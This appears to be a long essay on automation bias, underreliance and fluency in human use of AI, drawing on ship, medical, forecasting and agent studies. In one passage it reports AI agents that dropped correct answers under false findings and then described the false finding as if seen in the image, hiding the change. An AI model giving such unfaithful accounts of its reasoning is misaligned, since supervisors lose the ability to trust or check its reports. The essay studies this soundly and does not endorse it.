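| Machine | Failures a year | Share missed | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Slightly better | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Much better | 5 | 80% | 4 |
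| Much better, with nobody watching | 5 | 100% | 5 |

Halving the number of failures doubles the harm in this example, because the operator becomes four times as likely to miss each one. Cutting failures to a tenth reduces the harm even if the operator stops watching entirely. An operator who used to miss a fifth of failures can become at most five times as likely to miss each one, so any machine that fails less than a fifth as often must lead to fewer missed failures.

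The earlier model of how often an operator should check a machine leads to a similar conclusion. When faults become a hundred times rarer and the operator checks a tenth as often, the total time with an unnoticed fault still falls to a tenth of what it was.

The calculation assumes that the machine's use stays the same, but owners may respond to a more reliable machine by removing the people who would have caught its failures. When the NTSB wrote its report, organisations that certify ships already had rules for one-officer bridges, which were meant to save money by doing without a lookout. On the *Royal Majesty* it was the lookouts who saw the lights and the white water. A failure can also do more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. The ship was half a mile off course after an hour and 17 miles off by the end.

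Trials in medicine show how large the overall benefit of automation can be. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases both with and without AI help, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the AI and 91.7 per cent with it, so the share of wrong diagnoses was about half as large with the AI. The AI may have caused some of the remaining errors, but across 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, the pathologists were right about 450 more times with it than without it. A hospital that banned the system to prevent automation bias would probably have misdiagnosed more patients.

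### Wrong AI advice to clinicians

An average improvement does not show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but researchers can test this by planting errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

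Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, the better readers suffered more from using software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discerning readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share found by the six most discerning by 14.5 points. Strong readers don't need the prompts that help weak readers, and they have more correct judgements to lose.

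The effect may have little to do with machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A hospital that replaced its software with a second doctor would therefore not necessarily avoid the error.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate of error. In the study, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level at which a sample has enough tumour cells for a common DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, participants changed a right estimate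 to a wrong one by following incorrect AI advice, while in another 29 they corrected a wrong estimate by following correct advice.

So across the cases where people crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the AI, the advice did more harm than good. Yet people's estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can be true because estimates can get closer to the truth for most images and still cross the line in the wrong direction for a few. Those few errors may matter more to a patient whose treatment depends on the DNA test.

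### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the gap between 7 per cent and the radiologists' figures comes from the choice of denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 cases in which wrong advice overturned a right answer by all 560 assessments. In some of those assessments no such reversal was possible, because the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start. If, for example, pathologists had been right and then received wrong advice in 140 of the 560, the 38 reversals would be 27 per cent of the cases in which a reversal was possible.

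The radiologists' losses can also be expressed as a share of all cases. Very experienced readers lost 36.8 percentage points on the 12 of 40 mammograms with wrong suggestions, or about 11 per cent when spread over all 40. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of earlier medical studies that found rates between 6 and 11 per cent, using roughly their method of calculation. For inexperienced readers the converted loss is 18 per cent, so the choice of denominator doesn't explain all of the difference between the studies.

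The tasks also differed. Bad advice could move a pathologist's estimate from 60 to 45 per cent without causing an error as the study defined it, because both figures are above the 25 per cent threshold. BI-RADS has several categories, and a small shift can put a mammogram in the wrong one. More than half of the pathology participants had over 15 years' experience. The pathology participants had also first judged each image without advice, while the radiologists received the suggestion with the mammogram.

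Chance may have contributed to the pathology rate. People who estimate the same image by eye twice often give different answers, and some second estimates will cross the 25 per cent line whatever the AI suggests. Everyone in the study worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group repeated the task without it. Some of the 38 reversals, and some of the 29 corrections, might therefore have happened without the AI.

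The pathologists also worked under time pressure for half the images, with ten seconds for each. Under that pressure, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale much like the weight of advice. Each half had 19 wrong reversals, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

It is unclear whether this greater reliance was a mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two accounts of automation bias, one based on mental shortcuts and the other on excessive trust. The rise under time pressure fits the shortcut account, because a countdown gives people no reason to trust the AI more. But relying more on the AI could also have been sensible. When the pathologists worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points if they had to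 hurry, so they had good reason to give their own estimates less weight.

These trials tested people who could do the task themselves. Counting how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one would miss chatbot users who had no answer of their own. Their situation is closer to the "cognitive surrender" that Dolan described, in which people accept an AI's answers uncritically.

### Supervising software agents

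A software agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Its user becomes a supervisor, much like someone watching an autopilot. People usually start an agent so that they can do something else, and participants in the 1993 experiment missed failures because they had something else to do.

Unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot, many agents can stop and ask for approval before they act. The user no longer has to notice that something is happening, but must read each request properly. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, each takes 20 seconds to read, and one in 1,000 would do harm. Reading them all takes 67 minutes a day, and a harmful request appears every five days on average. Even if the user catches every harmful request, preventing each one takes more than five and a half hours of reading.

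Five and a half hours is worth spending to stop an action that would have deleted a company's customer records, but not one that would have misnamed a file. A user who approves everything unread may therefore be making a reasonable choice about most requests but a terrible one about a few. The designer can help by making routine actions easy to undo and asking only about the rest. If only 10 of the 200 requests were for irreversible actions, reading those would take just over three minutes a day. The user would also be less likely to start assuming that every request is harmless.

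Reading carefully helps only if the text reveals the problem. Roy and colleagues gave agents built on four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After answering, an agent could receive a false finding either from an image-analysis tool it chose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The agent based on the strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases with the tool and in 10 of 13 with the sentence. The weakest model's agent did so in over 80 per cent of cases either way.

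The numbers are too small to give reliable rates, and the two conditions differed in more than the supposed source. For example, an agent could avoid the tool's false finding by never using the tool, but it could not avoid the false sentence. The agents' explanations are more troubling for a supervisor, because an agent that switched to a wrong answer almost never mentioned that the finding conflicted with what it had seen. One agent had described the curve of the diaphragm as normal, but after the false sentence it reported that the normal curve was missing and presented this as something visible in the image.

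Someone who read only the final explanation would find a confident account of the image and no sign that the agent had changed its conclusion. Checking the agent's work against its own explanation is like checking the ship's position against a chart plotted from the same GPS. The supervisor needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the image itself or a test of the program the agent wrote.

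Supervising agents therefore poses part of the same problem as supervising an autopilot. Approval requests can spare the user long hours of watching, but they don't ensure that the user weighs the evidence, and an agent can complete far more steps in an hour than anyone can check. In much office work, though, mistakes are easier to reverse than a grounding. Automated tests, which aren't subject to boredom, can also check every step, provided they don't contain the same error as the agent's work.

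### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be enabled to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The requirement does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

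Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The manual for the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot warned that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and the master testified to having read all the manuals before joining the ship. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and detect when it is malfunctioning. The ship's officers needed that kind of help much more than a warning, because their equipment had replaced a satellite position with an estimate and indicated the change with two small abbreviations in another room.

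## Underreliance and the expectation of perfect machines

Underreliance rarely leads to an official inquiry. Investigators could trace the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* to a loose cable. But when a doctor ignores a correct suggestion, or a manager overrules a good sales forecast, the result is a slightly worse decision, which people may never connect with the rejected advice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, in which researchers know how well the machine would have done.

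### Losing trust after a visible mistake

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students viewed slides of army land and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own opinion. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, sometimes more than the aid's performance warranted. Lee and See cite an earlier paper by the same group for a similar pattern, in which people who initially expect perfect automation may abandon it when it proves imperfect.

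Someone could react this way by reasoning sensibly from a false assumption. Many familiar machines either work or are broken, and a calculator that gives one wrong sum is almost certainly broken. Suppose a student thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the aid is sound. The student also assumes that a sound aid errs on 1 slide in 100 and a broken one on half of them. After one mistake, Bayes' rule gives:

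chance that the aid is sound = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28

A single mistake cut the student's confidence in the aid from 95 to 28 per cent. If the student had known that even a sound aid errs on 1 slide in 10, because some shadows look like soldiers, confidence would have fallen only to 79 per cent. But this explanation protects trust just as well when the aid is broken, because the student can use it to excuse each mistake.

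### Why rejected machines stay rejected

Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust cannot grow. Overtrust is easier to correct, at least where mistakes are visible, because a person who relies on a bad system keeps running into its failures.

Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant, and each gives up for good if it gets two or more of their first five questions wrong. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, about 81 of them will leave through bad luck alone. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, about 472 will leave. Those 472 will not benefit from a later update that raises its accuracy to 90 per cent, because they will have already stopped using it.

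This loop may explain why a poor start does lasting damage to trust. Lee and See report that trust is more resilient when a system starts out reliable and then gets worse. The loop is weaker when people can watch the equipment work without relying on it. For example, a driver who ignores a navigation app's route can still see whether it would have avoided the traffic.

Lee and See conclude that trust does not collapse at any single level of reliability, because the timing and consequences of failures also matter, as do people's expectations. Estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 per cent, and the quality of the alternative to the automation probably explains some of the spread. Kantowitz and colleagues, who estimated 70 per cent, found that a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well, who were more confident of finding their own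 way.

Trust also depends on whether people can predict the errors. A small fault with unpredictable effects hurts trust more than a large, constant one, and Lee and See cite a study by Riley in which people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. When a fault is unexplained, people have reason to doubt the machine in all cases instead of avoiding it only in some.

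### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer and used real application data to forecast how well students had done. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie their pay for ten more forecasts to the model's or their own. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

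People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, but seeing their own forecasts did not make people significantly less likely to choose those. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model did better for 83 per cent of them. Even those who saw the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison. Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

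In the largest experiment, 1,036 people estimated where American states ranked for airline passengers. The researchers also asked them how well they thought the model and they themselves would do:

| | People who had seen no forecasts expected | People who had seen both expected | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Person's average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
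| States the model would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States the person would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

The bottom two rows show that people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get five times as many states exactly right as it did. Experience brought that expectation closer to the truth, but it made people's estimates of the model's average error worse. Those with experience seem to have learned that the model was imperfect and then underestimated its accuracy.

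People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own still expected the model to do better, so a low opinion of its accuracy cannot fully explain why many chose their own forecasts. Nor do the data support the theory that people choose a human because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right. Even among people who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

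Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. In many jobs that would be a fair reason to give a person another chance, but in this experiment only one forecast earned money, so improving with practice could not increase anyone's earnings.

A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. Users of an assistant can nearly always edit its output, which may make them more willing to accept its imperfections. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though they may have been better run in other ways.

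### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used the judge-advisor design. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier participants' answers. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted):

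| Task | Participants | Advice "from an algorithm" | Advice "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In a further experiment, 39 of 52 people chose to hear from an algorithm instead of another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the third task, and the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

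Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake, whereas some in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. So people may start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Most of Logg and colleagues' experiments compared algorithmic advice with advice from other people, which we tend to discount. When they repeated the airline task and let some participants choose between the algorithm and their own estimate, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

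Even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm relied on it too little. Logg and colleagues note that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move about halfway towards it, a weight of 0.5. The advice in the photograph task averaged 415 people's guesses and came within a pound of the true weight, so it deserved more than 0.5. Participants gave it 0.45, which was more than they gave other people's advice but less than they gave their own guesses.

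If these findings apply to assistants, experts should be the most likely to underuse them. Experts notice mistakes that a beginner would miss, and they have good answers of their own to fall back on.

### Overrating oneself

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied 249 people and found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted (cited in Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). This fits the pasteurisation-plant experiments, where operators weighed their trust in a controller against their confidence in their own skill.

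A person can know exactly how accurate a machine is and still underrely on it, because they overestimate their own accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the user knows this. Working alone, the user gets only 60 per cent right but believes they get 85, so they overrule the assistant whenever the two disagree. They end up with 60 right answers in 100 instead of 80. The user already knows the assistant's record, so they need to see their own.

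Simply undermining people's self-confidence would be a mistake, because someone with too little of it may stop checking an AI's output. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating what an AI gave them.

### Physicians who do no better than the model

Several medical trials have compared physicians who could use a language model with the model working alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise three:

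- In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself.
- In a second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), on decisions about patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.
- Everett and colleagues (2026) tried giving the AI's opinion before the physician's and after it. Both arrangements improved diagnosis, but again the pair did not clearly beat the AI.

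The physicians may have distrusted the machine and rejected good advice. That would fit the general pattern that when a machine outperforms the human, most combinations of the two do worse than the machine alone. But the physicians could also have done worse than the machine without rejecting any of its advice.

Suppose physicians working alone get 25 of 100 cases wrong, and the model, given the full notes, would get 20 of those 25 right. The physicians consult it on only 10 of the 20, because they feel sure of the others. In 2 of those 10, they leave out an important detail and the model gets the case wrong. It gets the other 8 right, but the physicians accept only 4 of those answers. They therefore gain 4 of a possible 20 right answers. Rejected advice accounts for only 4 of the 16 they miss, while 10 are lost because they didn't consult the model and 2 because they left out a detail.

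Each of these losses needs a different remedy. Evidence of the model's accuracy might persuade physicians to accept more of its answers, but it would not help them describe a case to the model. That takes training, or software that passes on the full notes. A hospital could find out which problem it has by comparing what physicians typed, what the model replied and what the physicians finally wrote.

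Scoring may also matter, because if graders give marks for a full written argument, a model that lists every possibility can outscore a physician who reached the same diagnosis in two lines. A small trial can miss a modest difference in either direction, so a physician using the model who does not clearly outperform the model alone is not necessarily doing worse.

In other medical experiments, clinicians followed wrong AI advice and became less accurate, which is hard to explain if they generally distrust AI. Bokov and colleagues also report that in meta-analyses from 2026, clinicians with language models did better on average than those without them, although the size of the benefit varied widely. So physicians do use the advice, and the trials suggest that they get less from it than they could, but not that distrust is the main reason.

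### The rising cost of overruling a machine

The better a machine becomes, the more it costs to ignore it. Suppose an expert gets 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements in 100 questions | Machine right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
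| 60% | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| 98% | 21.2 | 19.6 | 1.6 |

An expert who always overrules the 60 per cent machine is right to do so. With the 98 per cent machine, the same habit leads to 18 fewer right answers in every 100, and a disagreement is strong evidence that the expert has made a mistake. Nothing about the expert has changed, so someone who formed the habit with an early model may see no reason to drop it.

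Some models have now reached this level on difficult work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers a grader could check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working as an agent with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average.

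Astra initially seemed to have done worse because subtle errors in the experts' solutions led Chandra and colleagues to mark several more of its answers wrong. They found the errors when they went back to the experts, who had supplied the problems. Once the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answers proved right in every case.

A physicist who had compared Astra's answers with the original solutions would have seen what looked like a series of machine errors, which is what made Dietvorst and colleagues' participants less willing to use their model. The mistaken solutions would also have distorted a study of reliance. The study would have classed physicists as overrelying if they replaced a wrong answer with Astra's right one, and as relying appropriately if they kept the wrong answer. As models become more accurate than the people who write the answer keys, researchers will have to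 recheck the keys before they can say who relied too much.

Checking such a system by redoing its work also takes a lot of time. If an agent is right 98 per cent of the time and repeating its calculation takes a day, the repetition is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 days of work. This assumes that the physicist makes no mistakes when repeating the calculation. A quicker test, such as trying the formula on a simple case with a known answer, may be a much better use of the time.

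It is unclear whether people would turn away from a machine many times more accurate than they are after seeing it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues expected that people would keep using a machine if its advantage were large enough, but they did not test one with so large an advantage. The statistical models in their experiments made at best about half as much error as the participants.

Astra's score also does not justify relying on it for everything a physicist does. Chandra and colleagues gave the agents well-defined problems, and they stress that a physicist must first decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Insisting on doing every calculation by hand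 may waste days of a physicist's time, but declining to let an agent choose next year's research topic is probably appropriate.

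## Why fluent answers are taken for competent ones

A physicist can test an agent's formula on a simple case, but most people who ask an assistant about a rash or a tenancy agreement have no way to test the answer, so they judge it partly by how it reads. Assistants write very fluently. Fluency here means the ease, polish and detail of an answer's language, not its correctness. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, a study of AI advice on diabetes, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the term "fluency illusion" for polished wording that gives an answer more authority than its clinical content deserves.

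The argument behind the term has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Among people, fluent and detailed speech is some evidence of knowledge.
2. A language model's fluency varies little with whether it is right.
3. Users still read fluency as a sign of competence.
4. So users overestimate the answers that are wrong.

A user who trusts every answer equally will trust the wrong ones too much, even if their average trust is right. Whether they also trust the assistant too much overall depends on how often it is right, and the premises don't establish that rate.

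### What fluent speech reveals about people

Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, asked 100 people to describe pictures from subjects such as basketball and classic rock, then gave them a quiz on each subject. They counted the specific statements in each description, meaning those that went beyond what anyone could see in the picture, such as naming Stephen King in a photograph of him. People who scored above 90 per cent on the quiz made an average of 1.68 specific statements per description, against 0.55 for those who scored below 50 per cent. About 14 per cent of these statements were false. Detail was good evidence of knowledge because people who did not recognise King mostly left the name out instead of inventing one.

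Another 160 people read descriptions by two of the original participants and guessed which had done better in the quiz. They were right 65 per cent of the time after reading one description from each person, and 74 per cent after twelve. The 74 per cent is close to the practical limit, since someone who knew how both people had scored on half the quiz could predict the winner of the other half only 79 per cent of the time.

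Length was a much poorer clue, since knowledgeable people did not clearly use more words in Bower and colleagues' experiment. In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, a study of professional tasters, wine experts gave long descriptions and agreed with one another, while coffee experts gave short ones and did not agree. The length of their descriptions seems to have reflected the habits of their trade.

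Certainty can also mislead. Bangor University's *Five ways to tell if someone is an expert, or just confident* (2022) notes that people who sound confident often know what they are talking about, but that anyone can sound certain without being an expert. Packard and Berger (2017) found a case where novices sounded more expert than experts. Shoppers were more likely to choose a product that someone "recommended" than one that someone "liked", partly because recommending suggests expertise. Yet people who knew less about a product were more likely to say they recommended it, because they were less aware that tastes differ.

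The first premise therefore holds for specific detail, but only weakly for length and certainty. It also depends on people rarely making details up. Bower and colleagues found that judges who knew little about a subject gave people credit for false details as well as true ones. This did little harm when one detail in seven was false, but it would do more with a speaker who could produce a plausible name or date for any question.

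### What fluent writing reveals about a model

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of skill with language. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language to achieve something in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people think. The paper describes a common fallacy of assuming that anything good at language must be good at thinking.

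Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction between language and thought on evidence from the human brain. The brain areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all their language after a stroke, can still play chess and solve sums. These patients show that thought can survive without language, but the worry about assistants is that they can produce language without thought. As evidence of this, Mahowald and colleagues cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continued a sentence about the meaning of life with "people are just machines" and other remarks that were grammatical but made little sense together.

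*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction needs more justification, and that separate brain areas in adults do not prove that language and thought develop separately. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the two skills use different parts of a model. The fluency argument doesn't depend on either debate, because it requires only that a model's false answers be about as polished as its true ones.

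The way language models learn makes fluent errors likely. Nearly every page of training text contains examples of good grammar and orderly explanation, but very few may mention the colour of a turtle in a particular film. A model can therefore get the colour wrong in a well-written sentence. Mahowald and colleagues called functional competence "patchy", which is no longer a fair description of models that can solve research problems in physics. But better reasoning mainly makes errors rarer, and it gives no reason to expect the remaining ones to be badly written.

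A model's stated confidence could still help users spot its errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one task and found that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models could assign close to zero confidence to some wrong answers when a user supplied them, but up to 60 per cent when the answers were their own. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88 per cent against an accuracy of 79 per cent. Confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than accuracy did.

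*ConfidenceBench* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested 15 models on 200 questions, using a score that penalises confident mistakes. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, though several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence. The second premise is therefore safest if limited to style. Stated confidence can help to identify wrong answers for some models and questions, and it may become more useful as models improve.

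### What readers could tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared what a model's probabilities reveal about its answers with what readers can learn from its words. They gave multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

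The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants never saw the probability. They read the question and the explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study had 301 participants, who judged 40 questions each. In the first experiment, 122 of them read explanations in the models' usual style. The last two columns show AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

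| Model | Answers right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The model's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about three of every four comparisons. Readers favoured the right answer in about three of every five, compared with one in two for guessing. The model's probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but its explanations did not convey most of that information to readers.

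In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest, with about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones).

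Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the sure and unsure wording regardless of the model's real confidence. Readers responded to that wording, so hedging that matches a model's confidence might help them.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that readers overestimated the models' accuracy, but the size of that error is a poor guide to everyday use. They had chosen questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were wrong on 37 to 50 per cent of them. A reader who had found GPT-3.5 fairly dependable in everyday use could not have known that these questions were unusually hard for it. The AUC results are more informative because AUC does not depend directly on how many answers are right, although the wide range of confidence may have raised the models' own scores.

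Most of the readers also lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. After rating each multiple-choice answer, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at spotting the model's mistakes in it. Real experts might have been better at this, but people often ask an assistant about things they don't know.

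A model's explanation can omit uncertainty that its probabilities reflect. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward persuasive ones. Alternatively, once a model has written its answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it, much as people find more to like about an option after they have chosen it. The study didn't test either possibility, and both could be true.

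### Results with newer models

Models have changed a great deal since then, but readers in more recent experiments still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked people to rate the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They rated the right answers only slightly higher than the wrong ones, 3.77 against 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. When they later learned which answers were right, their trust in the right ones rose by 0.45 points and their trust in the wrong ones fell by 1.42. The size of the fall suggests how much they had believed the wrong answers.

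Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which their participants had studied enough to follow but generally not to solve. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long working that it produces before answering, or a separate explanation that argued the answer was right:

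| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and supporting explanation | 75% | 58% |

The last column follows from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report. Traces and supporting explanations both made people much more willing to accept right answers and only slightly more willing to accept wrong ones, so their judgements became a little more accurate. The table therefore doesn't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them, although with about 200 judgements in each group, the improvement could be chance. The table shows more clearly that people in all three of these groups accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

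Explanations can also make people feel they understand a model better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

### Conversational tone and warmth

A friendly tone has almost no connection with knowledge, whereas length and detail have some. Experiments that change only the tone are therefore a cleaner test of whether users respond to manner rather than content.

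Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, and had it give each of them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and less so with others. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the more conversational version more credible. The researchers suggest that a conversational manner weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition.

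That explanation differs slightly from the fluency argument because it concerns how machine-like the assistant seems, not how much it seems to know. Because all the health information was false, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational tone would have raised belief in true claims just as much. If it would, the tone makes people more trusting in general but no worse at telling true claims from false ones.

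In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, along with answers from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, three right and three wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web before giving their own answers.

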